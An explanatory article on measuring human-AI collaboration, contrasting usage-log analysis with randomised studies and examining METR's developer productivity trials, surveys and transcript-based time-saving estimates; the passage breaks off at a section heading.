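# Measuring Human-AI Collaboration in Production and in the Laboratory: What Each Method Can Show

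## What usage logs and controlled studies each record

Human-AI collaboration is work that a person and an AI system do together. A programmer may have a model write part of a program, or a radiologist may read a scan alongside software that marks suspicious areas. Researchers study such work in two main ways. Some analyse usage logs, also called telemetry, which AI products record automatically as people use them. Others run controlled studies, in which they set the conditions and usually assign people at random to work with or without the AI. The two methods are prone to different errors, so it matters a good deal which one supports a claim about AI and productivity, or about AI and human supervision.

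Suppose a company has given a coding assistant to its thousand programmers, and its managers want to know whether the tool helps and whether anyone checks its work. A log analyst would use the company's usage data to count who uses the assistant and how many tasks users and non-users finish each week. To see whether users check the assistant's work, she would count how often they approve, edit or reject its suggestions. By the afternoon she would have figures on every programmer, covering months of ordinary work.

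An experimenter would give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the programmers, withhold it from the rest for a month, and compare the two groups' output. To study checking, the experimenter might insert known errors into the assistant's work and count how many people catch them. These experiments take longer than analyzing usage logs and cover fewer people and tasks. The company also loses any benefit the assistant would have given the programmers who went without it that month.

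### What goes into a log

Logs from AI products that act on a user's behalf use some terms of their own. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Each use of a tool is a tool call. A permission prompt is a request for the user to allow a tool call before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows one before every action unless the user changes the settings.

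Anthropic's researchers define a turn as the time from when Claude starts working until it stops because it has finished, it has a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn in Claude Code takes about 45 seconds. Anthropic's developer documentation uses "turn" for a single cycle in which the model replies and the software runs the tools that the reply called for. A request that takes the agent through twenty such cycles is one turn by the first definition and twenty by the second, so anyone comparing turn counts across two sources needs to check which definition each source uses.

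A session is a stretch of connected work, and the analyst often decides where it starts and ends. *RECAP* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a system for recording how programmers work with AI, starts a new session after 30 minutes without activity. Anthropic can link requests inside Claude Code into sessions. It cannot reliably do this for its public API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, so its researchers examine tool calls there one at a time. An agent that looks unsupervised from single tool calls may have a person reviewing its output later, in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

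Usage logs can miss AI use that happens outside the logged tool. During a two-week project in a university course, He and colleagues recorded students' conversations with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and a detailed history of their code edits. All 41 students produced edits, but only 29 produced conversations, because the others used AI elsewhere, such as ChatGPT in a browser. An analyst with only the conversations would have had no data on those twelve students and might well have concluded that they worked without AI. One student manually transferred a suggestion from ChatGPT into Copilot, and it would have looked like the student's own idea if the student hadn't mentioned its source.

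Other gaps concern events that the logs do record. In *Understanding User Behavior Through Log Data and Analysis*, Dumais, Jeffries and colleagues (2013) explained that search engine logs hold a great deal about what people do and very little about why. When someone leaves a page of search results without clicking, the log entry is the same whether the results were useless or the answer was already on the page. Similarly, when a user stops replying halfway through a conversation with an AI assistant, the log doesn't show whether they solved the problem or gave up. A log contains a user's intent, meaning what they wanted and why they acted, only if they happen to state it.

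Asking users can sometimes explain a pattern in the logs. Dumais and colleagues describe an analysis of an office communication system whose logs showed that people were more likely to answer the phone when their status read "busy". Nothing in the data explained why, but a survey found that busy people assumed a call was important because the caller had chosen to phone when an email would have been enough.

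Logs are still useful because they capture rare events and behavior that people would not mention or remember. If fewer than one person in a hundred clicks on a banner advertisement, as in an example from Dumais and colleagues, a laboratory would need an enormous number of visitors to collect enough clicks to study, while a browser log holds millions. The moments that matter most in supervising an AI system, such as a user stopping an agent just before it deletes the wrong files, are probably rare too.

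Log data can come from an experiment. Dumais and colleagues sort studies by where the data come from (laboratory, field or log) and, separately, by whether the researcher only observes or also varies something. A company runs an experiment when it shows two versions of an assistant to random halves of its users and measures the outcome from its logs. The trouble with most telemetry is that nobody assigned users to different conditions.

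### The missing comparison

To say that a tool helped someone is to compare what happened with what would have happened to the same person, on the same work, without it. That second, unseen outcome is the counterfactual. No one can observe it directly, since a programmer cannot spend the same week both with and without the assistant. The log analyst therefore puts other people in its place, and compares users with non-users. What she gets is a sum of two things:

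> observed difference between users and non-users = effect on users + difference that would exist without the tool

In symbols, write Y(1) for a person's output with the tool, Y(0) for the same person's output without it, and E[… | users] for an average among users. Then

> E[Y(1) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users] = (E[Y(1) | users] − E[Y(0) | users]) + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users])

The right-hand side is the left-hand side with the users' unaided output subtracted and then added back. The first bracket is the effect the managers care about. The second is a selection effect, a distortion caused by systematic differences between the people in the two groups.

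Suppose the programmers who adopted the assistant would finish 12 tasks a week without it, and the others 9. If the assistant adds 1 task a week, the log shows adopters finishing 13 tasks and the others 9. The assistant accounts for only 1 task of that 4-task gap, and the existing difference between the groups accounts for the other 3. Selection can also hide an effect. If the adopters would finish only 8 tasks unaided, the same assistant would raise them to 9, the same as the others, and the analyst would see no difference.

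The formula applies to tasks as well as people. If programmers give the assistant their short, well-understood tasks and keep the difficult ones, AI-assisted tasks will take less time even if the assistant contributes nothing. Following the same people over time does not fully solve the problem, because someone who starts using an assistant in an unusually bad month will tend to do better the next month anyway.

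Random assignment removes the second bracket, even if no one knows what makes people differ. If half the company's programmers complete 12 tasks unaided and the other half complete 9, two large random groups will each average about 10.5 tasks unaided. If one group then gets the assistant, and it adds 1 task per person, the averages become about 11.5 and 10.5.

In practice, though, researchers can usually assign only the offer of a tool. If the 9-task programmers ignore the offer, the group that received it averages 11 tasks (half at 13, half at 9), while the other group still averages 10.5. The difference of half a task is the effect of offering the assistant. Dividing it by the share of people who took up the offer, one half, gives an effect of 1 task on those who used the assistant, as long as the offer alone changed nothing for the rest. It is not always obvious which of these two effects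 a trial report gives.

Controlled studies differ in how much of ordinary work they keep. In a laboratory study, researchers bring people in and set the tasks. A field experiment uses random assignment within real work, with the tasks and stakes that people would have faced anyway. A natural experiment is a half-way case, in which an outside event separates people in a way that has little to do with their own choices. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) mention two from software in *AIDev*. GitHub Copilot at first supported only some programming languages, so researchers could compare contributions across supported and unsupported languages. When one region temporarily restricted access to language models, another group estimated that productivity fell by 6.4% during the restriction. Such studies can use ordinary records and still have a comparison of sorts, but researchers cannot schedule the event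 and must rely on it having changed nothing else that mattered.

### How far statistical adjustment goes

An analyst who has only logs can go beyond the raw gap between adopters and non-adopters by comparing people of the same age, seniority and past output. Any difference that remains may be the tool's effect. The way to test this method is to apply it in a case where a randomised experiment has already measured that effect.

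LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, tested whether non-experimental methods could reproduce the results of a randomised trial of a job programme. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration offered temporary jobs to Americans with very poor job prospects, choosing among qualified applicants at random. The trial showed that the programme raised men's earnings in 1978 by $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from a national household survey, as an economist without a randomised trial would have done. The trainees earned $15,578 less than the men in the survey, or $8,067 less after adjusting for age, schooling and race. Adjusting for every variable he had, including earlier earnings, still produced an estimated loss of $1,228, whereas the experiment had found a gain.

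The first comparison failed because the men in the survey had earned about $19,000 in 1975, while the trainees had earned about $3,000. LaLonde's results for women are more worrying because the comparison group seemed well matched. It consisted of women on welfare who were out of work when surveyed in 1976 and whose earnings before the programme were close to the trainees'. The group passed the usual statistical checks, but the resulting estimate was still about $2,100 above the experimental estimate of $851.

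*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reanalysed the men's data with newer, improved methods. On one widely used version of the data, several methods produced estimates close to the experimental figure, which was $1,794 for that subset of men. Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, using the same methods to estimate the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The true effect was zero, but every method produced a large negative estimate. The trainees evidently differed from the comparison men in ways that the remaining variables did not capture. The close match on 1978 earnings was therefore partly luck, and an analyst without the experiment would have had no way to tell.

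All these methods assume unconfoundedness, meaning that among people who are alike on everything measured, who gets the treatment is as good as random. No test can prove this, though a placebo test can make it more or less believable. In data on Massachusetts lottery players that included six years of earnings from before the draw, the placebo test supported the assumption, and Imbens and Xu regard the adjusted estimates as credible. An analyst of AI logs can run a similar test by checking whether, after adjustment, future adopters already differed from their colleagues in the months before the assistant arrived.

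The second test case is closer to telemetry than the 1970s job programme, because its data came from the logs of a large online platform. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) examined 15 advertising campaigns that Facebook had run as randomised experiments. In one of them, a retailer's campaign with 25.5 million users, the experiment showed that seeing the advertisements raised purchases by 73%. Comparing eligible users who saw the advertisements with eligible users who did not gave an estimate of 316%. That estimate was too high because Facebook's system shows advertisements to the people most likely to buy, and because people who spend more time online both see more advertisements and buy more things. Matching users on age and gender lowered the estimate to 222%. With the richest set of variables, most methods came close to the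 experimental result for this campaign, but in half of the 15 studies the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three, whatever the method.

Adjusting for more variables did not close the gap. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the comparison on 663 advertising experiments, using machine learning to adjust for more than 5,000 pieces of information per user. For outcomes such as purchases, the median increase was 5% in the experiments and 24% by the better of their two methods. They attributed the difference more to the data than to the models. A brief auction decided whether a given person saw a given advertisement, and platforms do not usually keep the details.

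AI product logs probably have a similar gap, because they don't record how a programmer judges which tasks to give the assistant. Selection may well be milder among programmers than in advertising, since advertising systems are built to seek out likely buyers and no comparable system hands out coding assistants. We can't tell from the logs alone how strong that selection is.

### Kinds of validity

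Selection threatens internal validity, which is whether a difference in the people and tasks studied comes from the tool. The gap of 4 tasks between adopters and their colleagues is not a valid measure of the tool's effect, because a gap of 3 tasks already existed before adoption.

External validity is the extent to which a finding carries over to other people, tasks and settings. Even a flawless experiment in which students build a small web page with an assistant may be a poor way to predict how engineers would do when repairing a bank's old payment system. Random assignment does not improve external validity, and may even reduce it if people keep certain work out of the study, as developers did in the randomised trials of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

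Usage logs and controlled studies both rely on proxies, which are measured quantities that stand in for the one of interest. Construct validity is how well a proxy represents that quantity. In the course that He and colleagues recorded, one student spent 11 minutes returning to the same error three times with the assistant, as each superficial fix led back to the original fault. Counting prompts would make this look like highly active human-AI collaboration. Experiments that count prompts have the same problem as log analyses that do, even though they have a better comparison group.

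People also behave differently when someone is studying them, an effect called reactivity. A doctor who knows that researchers will grade her may read line by line an AI's draft note that she would normally skim. Dumais and colleagues note that laboratory participants may spend longer on a task than they otherwise would in order to please the investigator. Logs mostly avoid this problem, but only when people have nothing to gain or lose from what is logged. Dumais and colleagues also describe spammers who click on a search result repeatedly because the search engine ranks popular results higher. A company that rewards its staff for using AI should expect its logs to show more use, and should be slow to conclude that the staff find it useful.

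### Involvement and oversight

The managers' other question, whether anyone checks the assistant, raises a problem of construct validity. They want to know about oversight, that is, whether people can and do notice when an AI system is wrong and correct or stop it. A log records human involvement, which is any visible human act in a session, whether or not it checked the AI's work.

Human involvement is itself hard to count, as Anthropic's researchers found when they had Claude label tool calls by whether a human took part. In a sample they checked by hand, the label "no human involved" was nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled a call as involving a human when none had taken part, for example because the transcript contained a user's message that the agent was only moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its figures as an upper bound on human involvement, and they do not show how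 much of that involvement was oversight.

Two users can have similar approval rates (the share of requests they accept) but very different detection rates (the share of bad requests they refuse). Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and 10 of the requests are ones a careful person should refuse. A user who reads every request and refuses exactly those 10 has an approval rate of 99% and a detection rate of 100%. A user who presses "yes" without looking has an approval rate of 100% and a detection rate of 0%. Calculating the detection rate requires knowing which requests were bad, and the log doesn't record that.

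Logs can also understate oversight. A user who has switched off permission prompts may be watching the agent's work closely, or testing every result before accepting it, and leave almost no trace of either in the log. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving each action. That seems right, but it makes oversight even harder to measure from logs. Whether a person is in a position to intervene depends on what they would do if something went wrong, and the log of a session where nothing went wrong doesn't record that.

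An experimenter can plant a harmful command among an agent's requests and see who refuses it, already knowing the right answer. But people look harder when they suspect a trap or have recently caught an error. If the experimenter plants a harmful command in every tenth task, to get enough cases in an afternoon, the study measures how well people catch frequent errors. In ordinary work, real ones might occur once in a thousand tasks.

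## METR's randomised trials of developers and the tasks they withheld

METR ran two randomised trials of AI tools in ordinary programming work. In the first, in early 2025, the tools made experienced developers slower. In the second, which began that August, many developers refused to work without AI or withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR decided it could no longer trust its estimate.

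### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. The 16 participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

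Each developer listed real work they wanted to do, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split anything that would take longer than two hours. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed" by a simulated coin flip only after the developer had made these forecasts. On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers submitted each finished task as a pull request, a proposed change that another developer usually reviews, and reported how long it had taken, including any fixes after review. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

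The developers fixed the list of tasks before randomisation, so AI could not change what the researchers counted. It can, however, change output measures such as lines of code. Relative to the forecast length of the task, developers wrote 47% more lines of code when they could use AI, even though they took longer. That difference may be due to chance (p = 0.16), but judging the tool by lines of code would have wrongly suggested that it made developers faster.

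The main estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of completion time:

> log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of 0.174 means tasks took 19% longer. Including the forecast makes the estimate of AI's effect more precise, because the forecast predicts task time well. It also corrects for the slightly harder tasks that the coin flips happened to put in the AI-allowed group (an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 in the other group). A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%. In its report on the second trial, METR (2026) gave the 95% confidence interval for the 19% estimate as 2% to 39%.

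AI slowed the developers down, but before starting they had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%. After the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, which was 39 percentage points from the measured result. Outside experts were further off, with those in economics predicting a cut of 39% and those in machine learning 38%. The developers misjudged AI's effect on their times, though their forecasts correlated reasonably well with the actual times (about 0.6 in both conditions).

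After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. This is poor evidence that the tool saved them time, although in a usage log it would look like a sign that the tool was useful. It may have been useful in another way, since a few developers said that working with AI took less effort.

Becker and colleagues checked several ways the result could be an artefact. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' reported times. In the recordings the researchers labeled by hand, developers used no AI in about 16% of the tasks that allowed it, and used it in 3 of the 54 tasks that forbade it. The 19% is therefore the effect of allowing AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. Developers failed to finish only a few of the tasks they had committed to, seven without AI and six with it.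 Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%.

The trial also produced data on oversight, which suggest that developers were checking the AI's work but don't show what share of its errors they caught. Cursor's usage data showed that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In a survey, 75% said they read every line of AI-written code, and recordings show that they spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output.

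Even in 2025, it was uncertain how far the slowdown applied beyond these 16 people. Developers lost more time on tasks they knew well, and Becker and colleagues warned that people working on small new projects might well gain. One participant said the tasks came "from the small end" of his normal work, and they left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. According to *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later reanalysis, a repeat of the study could plausibly find anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase, even with no improvement in AI, if the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials.

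The 19% figure describes how the tools of early 2025 affected experts working on code they already knew. It is now out of date, because AI tools have improved a great deal since. The mismatch between developers' beliefs about their speed and their measured times may persist with newer tools, and it matters for interpreting the second trial.

### The second trial

METR kept the basic design but recruited more widely. The 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR cut the pay to $50 an hour.

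Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) pooled both groups and found a 6% time saving. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the returning developers' change from a slowdown to a saving is larger than chance alone would usually produce, though the ten who came back may differ from the six who did not.

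METR nevertheless called the new data an unreliable signal of AI's effect, for reasons that have little to do with the number of tasks.

Recruitment was the first problem, because anyone who joined had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers would not accept that. One developer from the original trial wrote that they would like to help, "but also I really like using AI!" The trial was therefore missing some of the keenest AI users. METR had also cut the hourly rate by two-thirds, which may have kept some developers away. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the trial cannot separate the two causes.

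Developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% told METR they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR paid by the hour, so this developer gave up 20 hours' pay to avoid the risk of having to do the work without AI.

Developers who refused to join or withheld tasks did so before tasks were randomly assigned. The comparison between the two conditions is still fair for the remaining tasks, in the sense that chance alone decided which of them got AI. But external validity is weaker, because those tasks no longer represent the developers' work.

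Leaving tasks unfinished is more damaging than withholding them, because it happens after random assignment and makes the two groups of tasks different. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Suppose each condition has five tasks that take 2 hours unaided and five that take 10, and AI halves the time for all of them. If developers complete every task, the averages are 6 hours without AI and 3 with it, a saving of 50%. If they abandon three of the long tasks in the no-AI condition, that average falls to about 4.3 hours, and the saving appears to be 30%. METR's adjustment for forecast times should correct much of this, but it can't correct for tasks that developers abandoned because they turned out harder than forecast.

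Timing tasks also became harder. Developers often do something else while an agent works alone for long stretches. Suppose a task would take 40 minutes by hand. With AI, the developer spends 10 minutes instructing the agent and checking its work, and fixes an unrelated bug during the 50 minutes the agent is working. Reporting the full 60 minutes makes the task look 50% longer with AI and ignores the other bug fix. If the developer reports only the 10 minutes of attention, the task looks 75% shorter, but this leaves out the effort of switching back and forth. Some developers told METR that they found it hard to say how long such tasks had taken.

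Even if completion times are measured correctly, the work completed with and without AI may differ. Some participants said that the quality of their finished code, or the amount of testing and documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. METR considers this problem and the timing problem less serious than the selection of developers and tasks.

### How withheld tasks change the estimate

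Suppose that AI cuts time by 5% on 60% of a developer's tasks and by 60% on the other 40%. The average saving across all tasks is

> 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60% = 27%

Now suppose the developer withholds half of the high-gain tasks. Of every 100 tasks, 60 low-gain and 20 high-gain ones reach the trial, and the average saving among them is

> (60 × 5% + 20 × 60%) / 80 = 18.75%

The trial's estimate is about 19%, and more data would only make it more precise. If the developer withheld every high-gain task, the estimate would be 5%. METR's regression, which averages logarithms, would instead give 33% for all tasks and 23% for the submitted ones, a similar gap.

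The size of the error follows a simple rule:

> true average − trial result = share of tasks withheld × (saving on withheld tasks − trial result)

In the example, 20% of all tasks are missing, and the saving is 60% on those tasks and 18.75% on the rest, so the shortfall is 0.2 × (60 − 18.75), or about 8 points. The formula resembles the one for selection in usage logs, but here selection makes AI look less useful, because the tasks that suited it best were the most likely to be missing.

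METR knows neither of the quantities on the right-hand side. Its figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks, and the share of tasks withheld could be much smaller. The pooled saving is 6%. If AI cuts the time for withheld tasks by 90%, as in the developer's example of 2 hours against 20, the true average saving is about 14% with 10% of tasks missing and about 31% with 30% missing. That difference would matter to a business deciding what to spend on AI, but the trial data cannot determine the true saving.

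### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR argues that its estimate is likely a lower bound on AI's effect on these developers' productivity. The estimate probably does understate the time saved, but the data don't establish the minimum that "lower bound" implies.

METR's argument holds only if AI saves more time than average on the withheld tasks. METR observed only that developers expected this, and developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI would save them time. They could still be right about which tasks benefit more than others. TFD tested this on the second trial's data and found that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This supports METR's argument only weakly, since TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and TFD gave no measure of uncertainty.

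TFD then made a rough correction by assuming that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing, and that their gains would have been near the top of those observed. This raised the estimated saving to about 20%. The assumptions were chosen to favour large savings, but they are all based on work that developers were willing to submit. If AI speeds up the missing tasks tenfold, even 20% could be too low.

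Sampling error is a separate problem, because an estimate that is too low on average can still be too high in a particular trial. The interval for new recruits runs from 15% less time to 9% more, so the data are compatible with AI having slowed them slightly on the tasks they submitted.

Some errors may instead lead the trial to overstate the gain from AI. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who are used to AI are now slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. If so, some of the measured saving comes from lost practice. This doesn't matter to a company wondering what it would lose by taking AI away next week, because its staff are out of practice too, but the trial could overstate how much more productive programmers are than in 2021. Reluctance to work without AI could have a similar effect. One participant compared working "the old fashioned way" to crossing a city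 on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and people who feel that way may not work at their best when AI is off limits.

A further question is what kind of productivity the estimate is supposed to bound. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of "uplift", its term for the gain from AI. Uplift on old tasks is the speed-up on the work people did before AI was available. Uplift on new tasks is the speed-up on the work they choose once they have it. Uplift in value is how much more worth they produce, allowing for the change in what they do. Under certain assumptions,

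> uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for pull requests, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The original workload would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new workload takes eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies between these two figures, depending on how much the extra pull requests are worth. If each pull request instead takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the bounds widen to 67% and 200%.

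Many of the tasks that developers withheld were probably what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Some would have taken 20 hours before AI, and nobody would have spent that long on them. Including such tasks in the trial would raise the measured time saving considerably, but would raise the value of the developers' work much less.

This could support METR's view. If the tasks left after withholding are mostly the kind people did before AI, the trial measures something close to uplift on old tasks, which should be lower than the uplift in value. But that ordering depends on people knowing how much AI speeds up each task and dividing their time accordingly. Participants in the first trial used AI even though it slowed them down, and METR acknowledges that mistaken beliefs could reverse the order.

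METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. In its fuller account of the trial, METR is more cautious and calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any increase in speed. METR bases its belief that developers had become faster by early 2026 on conversations with participants as well as on their measured times. The belief may well be correct, but the conversations are the kind of evidence that misled people in the first trial.

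### Other ways to run the experiment

METR has proposed several changes to the design. Each of them removes some of this selection, and each brings in other problems.

If researchers assign the tasks, developers cannot withhold any, though they can still refuse to take part. The tasks then reflect the researchers' choices instead of the developers', which is partly why Becker and colleagues had let developers choose. They cite an earlier study in which programmers with AI were 56% faster at building a very basic web server, a self-contained exercise that had probably appeared many times in the AI's training data. Familiarity with a million lines of code does not help with such an exercise, but it seems to be one reason the developers in METR's first trial gained so little from AI.

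A fixed-task study can also avoid refusals if nobody has to give up AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes that researchers estimate how long each task would take a person without AI, then time engineers doing it with the latest tools. Fifty tasks averaging an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 for every new model. Replacing the control group with an estimate saves money and effort, but any error in the estimate carries over into the result. If the experts guess 80 hours for a job that would take 40, the measured gain doubles.

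METR's own pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), still used random assignment, but it assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, rather than to work with or without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, people who would refuse to work without it might still join the study. However, the study covered only one task and doesn't show how much either model adds to a person working alone.

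Researchers could instead randomise developers rather than tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, because tasks would not be assigned individually. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part, since risking a month without AI is harder to accept than doing half of one's tasks without it. Any who quit after learning that they were in the no-AI group would also make the two groups less comparable. The estimate would be less precise too. In the existing design each developer does tasks of both kinds, so differences in speed between developers largely cancel out, whereas the result of a trial that splits 57 people into two groups depends heavily on who is in each group. Over a month the two groups would probably also choose different work, so the researchers would need to measure its value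 as well as the time it took.

Short, intensive trials with higher pay are the most direct answer to refusal. More developers will accept a few days without AI than a few months, especially if the pay is good. It would have to be high, given that some developers turned down $50 an hour to do work they had already planned. But a short trial also makes it easy for developers to postpone tasks well suited to AI until the following week, without the researchers knowing. To detect this, researchers could ask for a full list of planned work before announcing the dates, then count how many tasks are postponed.

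Of these designs, short trials with such a list seem best for learning about developers' ordinary work, because they keep both real tasks and a no-AI condition. Fixed tasks are better for tracking progress between models. Neither design will include developers who won't work without AI at any price, and METR (2026) expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

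### Asking people instead

METR's other response was to survey 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked, in three differently worded questions, how much AI multiplied the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. It wanted both figures because people can save a lot of time on work that matters little, such as building a polished dashboard for data that doesn't need one.

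These figures are far above anything METR has measured in a trial. The 18% cut in time for returning developers means they worked about 1.2 times as fast, and the 4% cut for new recruits means 1.04 times. Part of the difference may be real, because the survey came months later, covered other kinds of workers, and asked about speed, which probably led people to think of the tasks they now do with AI. Part of it is probably the overestimation that appeared in the first trial. Subtracting that trial's 40-point overestimate from the survey figures would be a mistake, because it comes from 16 developers using tools that are now obsolete.

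The survey has its own selection problem. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who finish a long questionnaire about AI may have unusual views on it. The reason some enthusiasts stayed out of the trial did not apply to the survey, so the two methods could easily err in opposite directions.

METR looked for signs of exaggeration in the survey answers. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious, and METR leans towards the former. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring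 a slowdown. Both results can be true, since the people and the question were different, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with the figure of 2 times that respondents gave for March 2026 on the same value question.

Besides trials and surveys, METR has tried using transcripts from coding agents as evidence. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for seven METR staff, as a soft upper bound on their real gains.

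*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR looked at the output of a whole company, Anthropic. METR reviewed internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Developers cannot withhold tasks from a study of this kind, but it compares the company with its own past, so METR has to judge what else changed in the meantime. The estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that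 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning.

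## Estimating time saved from coding-agent transcripts

Transcript studies use what a coding agent has already recorded, including the user's messages, the agent's replies and its changes to the code, so nobody has to give up AI to take part. But a transcript doesn't show how long the same work would have taken by hand, so researchers have to estimate it. Amy Deng, who was looking for a cheaper alternative to randomised trials, used a language model to make the estimate in METR's February 2026 study.

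The study used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026, leaving out any with confidential information. For each person and each day, Deng calculated a time savings factor:

> time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

A factor of 4 means the work done with the agent would have taken four times as long by hand. METR reports its trial results as percentage cuts in time. A factor of f is a cut of 1 − 1/f, so a factor of 4 is a 75% cut.

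### The two estimates of time

Deng estimated the time with AI by adding up the 10-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message to Claude Code. Each window counts once, however many sessions the person had open, so someone who keeps four agents busy for an hour is counted as working for one hour. This avoids asking people how long a task took when they were also doing something else, a question some participants in METR's second trial found hard to answer.

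The rule is crude for short stretches of work. It counts a message that takes ten seconds to type as ten minutes, and may count half an hour of reading the agent's code as nothing. Checking that leaves no trace in the transcript can therefore lead to an overestimate of the time saved.

Two OpenAI models produced the estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions, but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then served as an LLM judge, a language model that reads and scores transcripts. Its instructions were to identify which of the user's requests had succeeded and estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same results. Failed requests, abandoned ideas and work that existed only because of the agent, such as setting up its configuration files, counted as zero time.

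The factors for individual staff ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 once Deng allowed for day-to-day variation. The person with the highest factor averaged 2.3 main agents running at once and used Claude Code for more than 11 hours on a typical active day. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5 agents, and none had a factor above 6.4. Running agents in parallel may well save time, but seven people are too few to separate the effect of this habit from everything else about the person who has it.

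### Checking the judge

Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and one estimated eight more from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimate was typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimate, and the correlation between their logarithms was 0.83.

That correlation is better evidence for comparisons between people than for the time savings factors themselves. A judge that doubled every human estimate would have a correlation of 1 but would also double every time savings factor. The actual judge gave longer times than the humans in most of the 34 cases. Adding up sessions over a month partly cancels out the errors on single sessions, but it doesn't correct a general tendency to overestimate.

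The human estimates are also guesses. Deng notes that 0.83 is higher than the 0.67 that developers achieved on another set of software tasks, but those developers were predicting times that were later recorded, which is a harder test. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, checked similar estimates against real times. On 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website, it found a correlation of 0.65 between the model's estimates and the average time of the five fastest human solvers. This is weak evidence about work inside a large codebase because Codeforces problems are self-contained puzzles.

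### Why the real gain is probably smaller

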